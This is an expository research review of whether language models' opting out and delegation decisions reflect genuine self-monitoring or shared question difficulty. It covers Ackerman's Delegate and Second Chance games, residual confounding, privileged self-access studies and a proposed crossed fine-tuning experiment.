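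Researchers could learn more from an illusion by testing whether it also appears in other tasks. If a monkey wrongly judges that it remembers black drawings better than grey ones, it should bet high on the black ones, decline a second look at them and spend less time studying them, even if it has never had the chance to learn to do these things for black drawings. A learned link between black lines and high bets would not produce all three behaviors. A general expectation that black drawings turn out well might produce them, but that expectation would be about the drawings, not the monkey's memory.

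## Does a language model's opting out track more than the difficulty of the question?

Researchers have separated confidence from difficulty in animals by changing what the animal sees or knows. The fullest attempt to separate them in language models uses statistics instead. In his Delegate Game, Ackerman recorded the visible signs of difficulty in each question, then checked whether a model's opt-outs still matched its own failures after he controlled for those signs.

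### A teammate with a record

A baseline test first recorded which questions each model got right. In the game, the model saw questions from that test again and either answered each one or passed it to a teammate. The goal was to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The prompt also showed 50 other questions from the same set, with the model's own answers, not marked right or wrong, and whether the teammate had got each question right. Ackerman constructed the teammate's record, so he could vary how good the teammate appeared to be.

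He used two established question sets. GPQA contains hard multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA asks for short factual answers on many topics. The sets differ in both subject and format, so he also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. The results cover 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025. Newer models have since surpassed all of them. Their average accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% with multiple choice and from 9% to 42% with short answers.

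Ackerman added the teammate to make imitation less useful. If a model could simply pass, it might decline the questions a typical person would decline, but the teammate's record suggests that different questions are hard.

He compared this with a plain version of the game, in which models could either pass or answer and gain or lose a point. He also asked models what percentage of college-educated people would know each answer. These estimates predicted passing better than they predicted delegating, with an AUROC 0.07 higher (p = .0046). So adding the teammate reduced the influence of how hard people would find a question, but did not eliminate it.

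### Subtracting the visible cues

Ackerman's main measure is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two things after removing what a third thing can predict about each of them. Call the model's failure on the baseline test F, its delegation D and the question's difficulty H. With H as the only control, the formula is

r(F,D | H) = [r(F,D) - r(F,H) × r(D,H)] / √[(1 - r(F,H)²)(1 - r(D,H)²)].

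Suppose a model delegates purely according to difficulty, and difficulty correlates at 0.6 with both its failures and its delegation. If nothing else links failure and delegation, they correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. That correlation could be mistaken for self-monitoring, but the partial correlation controlling for difficulty is zero, because its numerator is 0.36 - 0.36.

Ackerman controlled for scientific domain and human difficulty ratings on GPQA, and for topic and answer type, such as a number, on SimpleQA. On every question set, he also controlled for the question's length and its percentage of non-letter characters. When a model's token probabilities were available, he added the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

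After these controls, many models still delegated more often on questions they had failed. The largest partial correlation across all models and question sets was 0.3. For a model that fails half the questions and delegates half, a correlation of 0.3 means delegating 65% of the questions it failed and 35% of those it got right. Few models showed the effect on all four sets, but newer models tended to show it more strongly.

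Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spread its probability over the answers in the baseline test, predicted delegation better. Its partial correlation with delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

The public cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own failures or entropy did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models delegating more on kinds of question they were better at. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they had done better than average on those questions. A model that delegated based only on its own chance of success would not be expected to do this.

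### Why the team rarely gained

A correlation of 0.3 can raise the team's score. Suppose the model above faces 100 questions and its teammate has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. The model keeps 50 questions and gets 32.5 of them right on average, and the teammate gets 25 of the other 50. The team scores 57.5, while either player alone would score 50. But if the teammate's chance is 70%, the team scores 67.5, less than the 70 it would score if the model delegated everything.

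Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above the better player's, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. The other models may have monitored themselves poorly, but some also had a strong bias toward answering, which can lead a model to delegate badly even when it has good information about its own chances. OpenAI's models almost always showed this bias, and some models tended not to delegate even when the teammate's record was perfect.

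When models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers also differed from those they gave in the baseline test. The baseline is therefore an imperfect record of what a model would have answered during the game, which would tend to lower the correlations. When Ackerman removed the changed answers, the newer models' advantage shrank but didn't disappear.

Small changes in context can also directly change how often a model delegates. In *Nudgeability* (2026), reasoning models chose whether to hand a task to a tool, and the experimenters inserted a sentence into their reasoning. A neutral sentence, expressing neither confidence nor doubt, usually made little difference. But for Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, it lowered delegation by 31 percentage points, more than a sentence expressing confidence did.

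### Difficulty that the controls miss

A correlation that remains after the controls points to a private cue only if the controls have captured the public ones. Ackerman's controls include a question's length, for example, but no direct measure of how obscure its names are. The estimate of how many people would know the answer should partly reflect that obscurity, but he had it only for some models.

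Measuring the right cue badly also leaves some of it behind. Take again the model that delegates purely according to difficulty, and suppose the researcher has only a noisy measure of difficulty. If a share s of the variation in that measure reflects true difficulty and the rest is random error, the partial correlation is

0.36(1 - s) / (1 - 0.36s).

| Share of the measure that reflects true difficulty | Partial correlation left over |
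|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 |

This model has no private information, yet with a half-accurate control it would show a partial correlation of 0.22. Asking more questions doesn't fix this problem, called residual confounding, because a larger sample only makes the spurious correlation easier to detect. With 500 questions, even a partial correlation of 0.14 is about three standard errors from zero. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) found that false positives are most common when samples are large and the control is moderately reliable, and that their rate approached 100% in some of those cases.

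Ackerman's difficulty measures are probably far from perfect for this purpose, since they mostly concern what people find hard. On the mathematics problems that Lugoloobi's team studied, difficulty for students correlated at only 0.45 to 0.65 with estimated difficulty for the model. Squaring those figures gives a share of about 20% to 42%. Ackerman's true share may well be higher, because the estimates of model difficulty were noisy and he combined several controls. But the table shows that a control of ordinary quality could leave a correlation not far below his maximum.

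The controls can also hide real self-monitoring. A model that knows an answer may, for that reason, guess that many people know it. Its estimate of what people know would then contain some of its private information, and controlling for the estimate would remove that information. The correlations can't show whether this is happening because, as *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains, reversing the direction of cause between a control and a predictor leaves all the correlations the same.

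Ackerman accepts that he can't be certain he eliminated public cues or the effects of post-training. He replies that models from many developers succeeded, and that they did just as well on obscure facts, which developers are unlikely to have prepared them for. Success across developers makes a single company's training an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against cues learned in pretraining, because different developers' models learn from much of the same text. Success on obscure facts is also weaker evidence against public cues, because obscurity is itself a public cue. He also cites the variant in which models choose before they can answer, but that addresses response competition rather than difficulty.

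### What does entropy measure?

The higher correlations with entropy have the same problems. Entropy comes from inside a model, but it may largely reflect difficulty that all models share. For example, a question with two plausible answers may split every model's probabilities in much the same way. An outsider could then use one model's entropy to predict which questions another model will delegate.

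Entropy also measures how evenly a model's probability is spread across answers, which is different from how likely the model is to be wrong. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has low entropy. Ackerman found that the probability of a model's favored answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. He therefore regards entropy as the fairer test of whether a model uses its internal signal, even if that signal predicts errors poorly.

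In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They then compared these predictions with the models' actual accuracy and consistency, which is high when entropy is low.

The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but mostly followed consistency on more distant topics. On unfamiliar medical topics, for instance, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It gave high predictions for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong answer.

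A language model like this might opt out sensibly in many subjects, because its consistent answers are usually right. But it would be responding to the absence of a favored answer, as the response-strength model assumes an animal does.

### Other models as a measure of difficulty

A better control would measure how hard each question is for language models. A researcher could give every question to other models of similar ability and add the share that answer correctly to Ackerman's controls. The other models see only the question, so they can respond to its public cues but not to the tested model's private ones.

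Suppose that, on each of 100 questions, exactly five of ten other models answer correctly. The tested model gets 50 right when it has to answer them all. When it can delegate, it delegates 30 of the questions it would get wrong and 15 of those it would get right. It gets 35 of the remaining 55 right, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 64%. The other models' accuracy can't explain this 14-point advantage, because their accuracy is the same on every question.

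The size of the group matters, because a count based on few models is noisy. If the true chance that a model gets a question right is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the models succeed independently once that chance is fixed, the share of the measure that reflects true difficulty is n/(n + 2) for n models. In the example of the model that delegates purely by difficulty, this gives:

| Other models | Share that reflects true difficulty | Partial correlation left over |
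|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.09 |
| 50 | 96% | 0.02 |

Models from the same developer tend to share gaps, so ten related models would provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Asking one model 50 times wouldn't replace asking different models, because the result would reflect that model's own gaps.

Shared difficulty is a serious alternative to self-monitoring as an explanation for opting out, because models often succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of mathematics questions. They trained probes to predict a model's success from its own activations or from another model's. Across all the questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

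They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% in predicting its success. In mathematics there was still no advantage. So these models do contain a modest amount of private information about factual knowledge, but a model may not use it to opt out.

This doesn't favor a self-monitoring account of the Delegate Game. If private information had driven delegation, one might expect a stronger effect on factual questions than on reasoning questions. Ackerman expected this too, but found no significant difference (p = .32 for correctness and .59 for entropy). The comparison is loose, since his reasoning questions were about science and his models were mostly larger, but shared difficulty would explain the result.

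A second control should cover weaknesses that are specific to one model but that outsiders can observe. If a model is bad at French history, other models' accuracy won't reveal this, but a record of its past answers will. The researcher could train another model on that record and use its predictions as the control.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict its own success on exam questions and Qwen2.5 72B to predict Llama's. Qwen, the outsider, was right about as often as Llama, 78.2% of the time compared with 77.6%. Accuracy depended most on which model's past results the predictor had learned from.

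These controls are strict enough to hide real self-monitoring. If ten models all lack the same fact and each detects its own gap, other models' accuracy will explain the opt-outs. A correlation that disappears under these controls would not show that the model relied only on cues in the question, but one that survives would be much better evidence of a private cue than Ackerman's.

### Holding the question fixed

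Comparing a model's answers to the same question avoids the need to measure difficulty. If the model answers a question several times and is sometimes right, a researcher can check whether its right answers come with higher confidence than its wrong ones. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) pairs right and wrong answers to the same question and finds that the larger the gap in confidence, the more often the right answer has the higher confidence. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) calculates an AUROC for each question and averages them, leaving out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

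This works for confidence in an answer that already exists, since a model could judge that answer by rereading it. It doesn't suit an opt-out that comes before the answer, because when the prompts are identical, right and wrong answers differ only because of the random choice of tokens made later.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) come closest to an independent follow-up of the Delegate Game in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form, first without an opt-out and then with one. To measure difficulty, they ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question with the answer options in different positions and counted how often it was right. They also controlled for the meaning of the question and for how easily a search could retrieve relevant text.

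GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its opt-outs in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any control. Difficulty, measured by GPT-4o's success over 20 runs, added little once the analysis included confidence (p = .053). This measure is a stronger control than Ackerman's in one respect, because it reflects GPT-4o's own gaps as well as shared difficulty.

But opting out didn't improve GPT-4o's accuracy much. It opted out of 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better, with an AUROC of 0.90. If right and wrong answers have bell-shaped distributions of confidence, keeping only the 43% of answers with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of about 94%. So GPT-4o's opt-outs followed its confidence only loosely.

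The instructions also make it easy to give a first-order explanation of the opting out. The model was told that some questions might have no correct answer, and to choose option 5 if none looked clearly correct. It could comply by comparing the appeal of the options, which were all presented together.

Kumaran's team then kept the questions the same and added a pattern of activity associated with high or low confidence to the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model opted out of 66.5% of questions with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7% with the strongest high-confidence pattern. No property of the questions can explain this difference.

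It is less clear what the pattern represents. The team found it by contrasting trials on which the best answer was much more probable than the opt-out with trials on which the gap was small, so it could act partly by making option 5 less attractive. About two thirds of its effect came from moving probability between the opt-out and the answers, as response competition would also predict.

### Confidence measures and newer models

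Most recent work reports an AUROC or a version of meta-d' over a mixture of questions, so it doesn't hold difficulty fixed. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) used token probabilities as the confidence of four small models answering trivia questions, and found AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85. A model could score in this range without private cues, as the simple cue-reader that recognized only easy and hard tests did.

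Meta-d' is also a problem for open-ended questions, because it requires a choice between two alternatives, which a question such as "Who painted this?" doesn't offer. Cacioli explains that if researchers force the data into that form, they calculate both d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio comes out near 1 whatever the model does. He instead measured how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. On trivia, the models' confidence removed between 15% and 30% of that uncertainty.

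Grading errors had also affected his results. The original scoring program missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, often because the right answer was inside a longer sentence. After correcting this, he no longer found that less accurate models had more informative confidence.

With two-choice questions, meta-d' is at least well defined. In early 2025, Wang, Wu and colleagues used a related method in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* to separate self-assessment from ability in older models such as GPT-4. Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-d' where the task allows it, but note that researchers have recently disputed whether the ratio of meta-d' to d' is independent of the subject's ability at the task.

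No one seems to have published a replication of the Delegate Game on models released in 2026 yet. The nearest test is one part of Cacioli's battery, in which models could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time. But Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, and declining has a higher expected score than answering directly only when the chance of being right is below 25%, so it rarely had a reason to decline. To learn anything from when such models decline, a researcher would need questions they often get wrong.

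In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated the confidence of models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly from each model's success on similar past tasks. Another model's record usually worked almost as well as the model's own, as expected if the same questions are difficult for both models, but it failed where the two models made different errors. A new Delegate Game could concentrate on questions where another model's record is a poor guide to when the tested model should opt out.

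## Can a test be built in which difficulty is no guide to the right choice?

To interpret the Delegate Game, a researcher has to measure how hard each question is and subtract its effect, and any difficulty the measure misses can look like self-monitoring. Another approach is to make the right response depend on a fact specific to the model being tested that the question doesn't reveal. The researcher then doesn't need to measure difficulty, because knowing it wouldn't help the model choose correctly.

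### A second answer to the same question

Ackerman tried this in the Second Chance Game by telling a model that its answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, whether or not it was. The model then had to choose a different answer without seeing its first one. The question's difficulty doesn't indicate which of the four options to avoid, so the model has to work out what it would have answered.

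A model may also change its answer just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman used the "lost in transmission" prompts as a neutral version of the game. If g is the share of answers that change in the game and n is the share that change in the neutral version, the normalized change rate is (g - n)/(1 - n). If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, the increase is 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, so the rate is 0.375. A model that always changes its answer in the game has a rate of 1.

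But picking one of four answers at random changes the answer 75% of the time, which in this example would give a rate of about 0.69. The table shows what Ackerman expected from this and the other rival strategies, with a dash where there is no clear prediction.

| Strategy | Beats chance on questions it first got wrong | Favors its original second choice when it changes | Entropy rises |
|---|---|---|---|
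| Choose at random | No | No | – |
| Choose an implausible answer | – | No | – |
| Make the choice noisier | – | – | Yes |
| Anticipate the earlier answer and avoid it | – | Yes | – |

Of the 12 model versions he checked, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often on both question sets in a way that no rival strategy could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in its non-thinking mode, did so only on the science questions. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 changed their answers more often and favored their second choices on both sets, but their entropy rose too, so added noise could explain their success.

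In an interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, GPT-4.1's changed answers matched its original second choice 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 73%. Switching at random among the other three answers would match the second choice a third of the time.

Even the best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have. Ackerman points out that someone who can reconstruct an earlier answer has no reason to repeat it. Someone who guessed without knowing the earlier answer would change it 75% of the time, and all the models changed their answers far less often than that. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of.

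Disbelief might explain some of this. A model that is sure of a correct answer has good reason to doubt a prompt that calls it wrong, and may repeat the answer even if it can predict its earlier answer. A researcher could avoid this conflict by giving the model a reason to change its answer that is unrelated to correctness, such as another player having already taken it.

The game also leaves a public cue in place, because an outsider can often guess what the model said. Suppose a second model shares the tested model's favorite answer on 70 of 100 questions, and always picks at random from the three answers other than its own favorite. Without any access to the tested model, it avoids that model's earlier answer on all 70 of those questions and on about 20 of the other 30, or about 90% overall. A stricter version of the game would give the same prompt to other models and score only the questions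 on which their favorites differ from the tested model's. In this example, the outsider would avoid the earlier answer on about 67% of those questions, while a model that could anticipate its own answer would avoid it on all of them.

### Hiding an answer without calling it wrong

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had already hidden models' earlier answers for another purpose in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then repeated the question with the earlier answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and added advice from a fictional second model. The advice agreed with the earlier answer, contradicted it or was blank.

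Gemma changed its answer on 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and on 13.1% when it was visible. With contradictory advice, the rates were 85% and 39%. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer.

When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, Gemma changed its answer less often the more confident it had been, in a nearly linear relationship. Answering the question afresh is enough to produce this pattern, without any memory of its earlier confidence. A model that gives its favorite of two answers with a probability of 90% will give the other answer 10% of the time when it tries again, and if the probability is 60%, it will switch 40% of the time. The same effect may explain why Ackerman's models changed the answers they had been unsure of.

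Gemma's response to contradictory advice doesn't require self-monitoring either. It switched answers most of the time when its confidence was below a threshold, and mostly kept its answer otherwise. The threshold was 0.77 when the adviser was said to be right half the time and 0.96 when it was said to be right 70% of the time. Advice would have this effect if it added to the other answer's score, since a strongly favored answer takes more to overcome.

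Hiding the answer is still useful because a visible answer itself influences the model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign up to 26% more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as a user's. A researcher who leaves the earlier answer in view may therefore measure the model's bias toward its own answer as well as its knowledge.

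### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Privileged access is information a system has about itself that an outside observer doesn't have. Researchers usually test for it by training two models on the same record of the first model's behavior. If the first model predicts that behavior better than the second does, it may be using private cues.

In the best-known early test, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical output, such as what its second character would be. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain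 the result.

The team then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 responses from another model, with no further training in self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. If the predictions had relied only on a record of the old behavior, they would have matched the old behavior more often, so they must have depended partly on the model's current weights.

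Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by simulating itself, working out what it would write and then reading off the second character. This fits their finding that models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review, because a model could hardly compose the whole output before replying. Self-simulation relies on private information, but it is first-order, because the model only has to process the prompt as usual and perform one more step on the result. The advantage also did not appear on every task. In predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's hints or doubts, GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time and Llama itself 74.5%.

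Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise a further objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself, so some advantage in self-prediction would appear even without privileged access. To control for this, they compared 21 open models, including copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

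One study measured which of two sentences each model found more probable, then asked the model which was better English. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match them better than they match a near-twin's probabilities. The study found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word, after controlling for similarity between models. But its models had no training in self-prediction, which Binder's models had needed, so both results can be right.

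A model can also seem to know its own settings by reading its output. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues asked four models to write a sentence and judge whether their sampling temperature, which controls how randomly they choose tokens, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it.

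Newer results are mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models learned to explain their own internal processing better than other models could, even when the other models were more capable. But an explainer also did better the more it resembled its target, as Song's account would predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behavior more than explanations from other models do. But those other models all came from different families, so this advantage could also be due to similarity.

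In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's responses to altered prompts. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

Ashuach and colleagues found a modest advantage when models disagreed on factual questions, which is the most relevant positive result for opting out. This advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which suggests that it came from each model's retrieval of facts.

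### Changing the model instead of the question

A researcher can alter a model's activations without changing the prompt, then test whether the model detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) did this by adding a pattern that represents a concept and asking the model whether it detected an injected "thought". The prompt is identical on altered and unaltered trials, so its wording can't reveal the right answer.

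But a model could pass by noticing only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt to be obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell altered trials from normal ones, but they also reported injected thoughts on many trials where only the prompt was strange. When the team added "the text was manipulated" as a possible reply, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Hampton's trials with no picture are open to the same objection.

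Singh's team also showed that a fact taken from inside a model can be predictable from the input alone. In a 2025 study by Li Ji-An and colleagues, models were given sentences labeled according to the models' own activations and learned to predict the labels for new sentences. Singh and colleagues matched this performance with a simple classifier given only the input, before the model had processed it. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama did little better than it would have by always giving the most common label.

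### Two copies with different facts

The closest match to manipulating an animal's memory is to teach different facts to two copies of one open model. An experiment could go like this:

1. The researcher invents 200 people, writes a birthplace for each and randomly divides them into sets X and Y.
2. Copy A trains on documents about set X, and copy B trains on documents about set Y, with the same templates and the same number of documents.
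3. Both copies get all 200 questions in separate conversations, with a meaningless letter for opting out. Neither has practiced opting out of questions about these people.
4. Both copies then answer every question without the opt-out, which shows what each one learned.

Every question now has the same difficulty, wording and topic for both copies, but one copy should answer it and the other should decline.

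The swap also cancels any accidental difference between the sets. Suppose the names in set X look more obscure, and both copies follow a rule based on wording that leads them to decline 70% of questions about X and 40% about Y. Copy A, which learned about X, declines 30 percentage points less often on the people it never learned about than on those it did. Copy B, which learned about Y, declines 30 points more often. The average of these two differences is zero, as it must be for any rule that depends only on the question and is the same in both copies.

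Now suppose each copy declines 20% of the questions it learned the answers to and 80% of the others, an average difference of 60 points. If there are 100 questions of each kind, and a copy gets 90% of the learned questions right and none of the others, it scores 45% when it has to answer everything. When it can opt out, it answers 80 learned questions and 20 others and gets 72 of those 100 right, for a chosen-forced advantage of 27 points.

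An observer with the training lists could predict these choices, just as an observer of Hampton's monkeys knew which trials had a picture. But the lists can affect a copy's choice only through its weights, because nothing in the prompt shows which copy is answering. The researcher could also look only at the facts a copy has studied, some of which it won't have learned despite equal training. If the copy opts out more often on those, the lists can't explain the difference.

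No published study seems to have used this crossed design. Park's team came close when they taught one model half of a set of fictional facts, but they didn't teach a second copy the other half, so they couldn't rule out a visible difference between the halves. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) varies how many paraphrases of each invented fact a model sees, then trains it to reply "I don't know" about the less familiar ones. This teaches the model to opt out, whereas the crossed design would test whether a model opts out without being taught which of these facts to decline.

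Materials for such a test already exist. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides documents about fictional events with matching questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses invented diseases and cures, and separately tests whether a model can produce a fact and whether it can recognize one.

Training on invented facts can have side effects, though. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how much more probability a model gave to real things being real than to invented things being real. One method of training on documents about invented things reduced this gap from 0.938 to 0.620. The model gave real things the same probability as before, so it must have given invented ones more. If this effect extended to people a copy had never read about, the copy would answer too many questions about them, and the experiment would underestimate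 its ability to opt out. Testing a third, untrained copy would show how much the training had changed opt-outs overall.

### Does the model know the fact or only the name?

A copy that has read ten documents about an invented botanist may simply find her name familiar. It could then follow the rule "answer if the name is familiar" and score almost perfectly on the test above. Familiarity would be a private cue, since the same name is familiar to one copy and new to the other. But it may still be a first-order signal, produced by the name itself, just as a picture can look familiar to a monkey.

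Singh and colleagues point out that people's apparent insight into their own memories can also come from familiarity rather than access to the memory. In real life, too, familiarity with a subject often occurs without knowledge of a particular fact about it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) notes that most new facts concern subjects a model has already encountered. For example, a model may have learned about Barack Obama but not where he was born.

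The researcher can make every name equally familiar by teaching both copies about all 200 people but giving them different facts. Copy A learns the birthplaces of set X and the professions of set Y, while copy B learns the reverse. Both copies then get questions about birthplaces and professions. A copy that relies on the name alone will opt out equally often whether or not it learned the answer. A copy that opts out more often when it didn't learn the answer must be using something more specific than the name.

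That could still reflect familiarity with a combination, such as this botanist and the word "birthplace". To equalize that, both copies could read ten sentences about where each person was born. Copy A would read the same town ten times for half of the people, and five different towns twice each for the other half. Copy B would get the reverse. The names and the combinations would be equally familiar to both copies, but each copy would have a single answer for only half of the people. Familiarity with the question would then predict no difference in opting out.

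If the copies declined more questions about the people with five towns, they might have learned that these people's birthplaces are disputed, which is a fact about the people. Response competition could also explain the result. Ten sentences about one town would make that town a strong answer, while two sentences about each of five towns would make five weak answers, and an opt-out with a constant score would beat the weak answers more often. A two-step choice, as in Ackerman's variant of the Delegate Game, would weaken this explanation but not rule it out.

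Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense, because every computation in a language model uses its internal states. In their comparison, an ordinary computer program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A copy that declines because no town has a high score is like the ordinary program. To show that a copy represents its own lack of an answer, they would want internal evidence of a monitoring process separate from the one that produces answers. One sign would be an intervention that made the opt-outs unreliable but left the answers intact, as the magnetic pulse did to the monkeys' waiting times.
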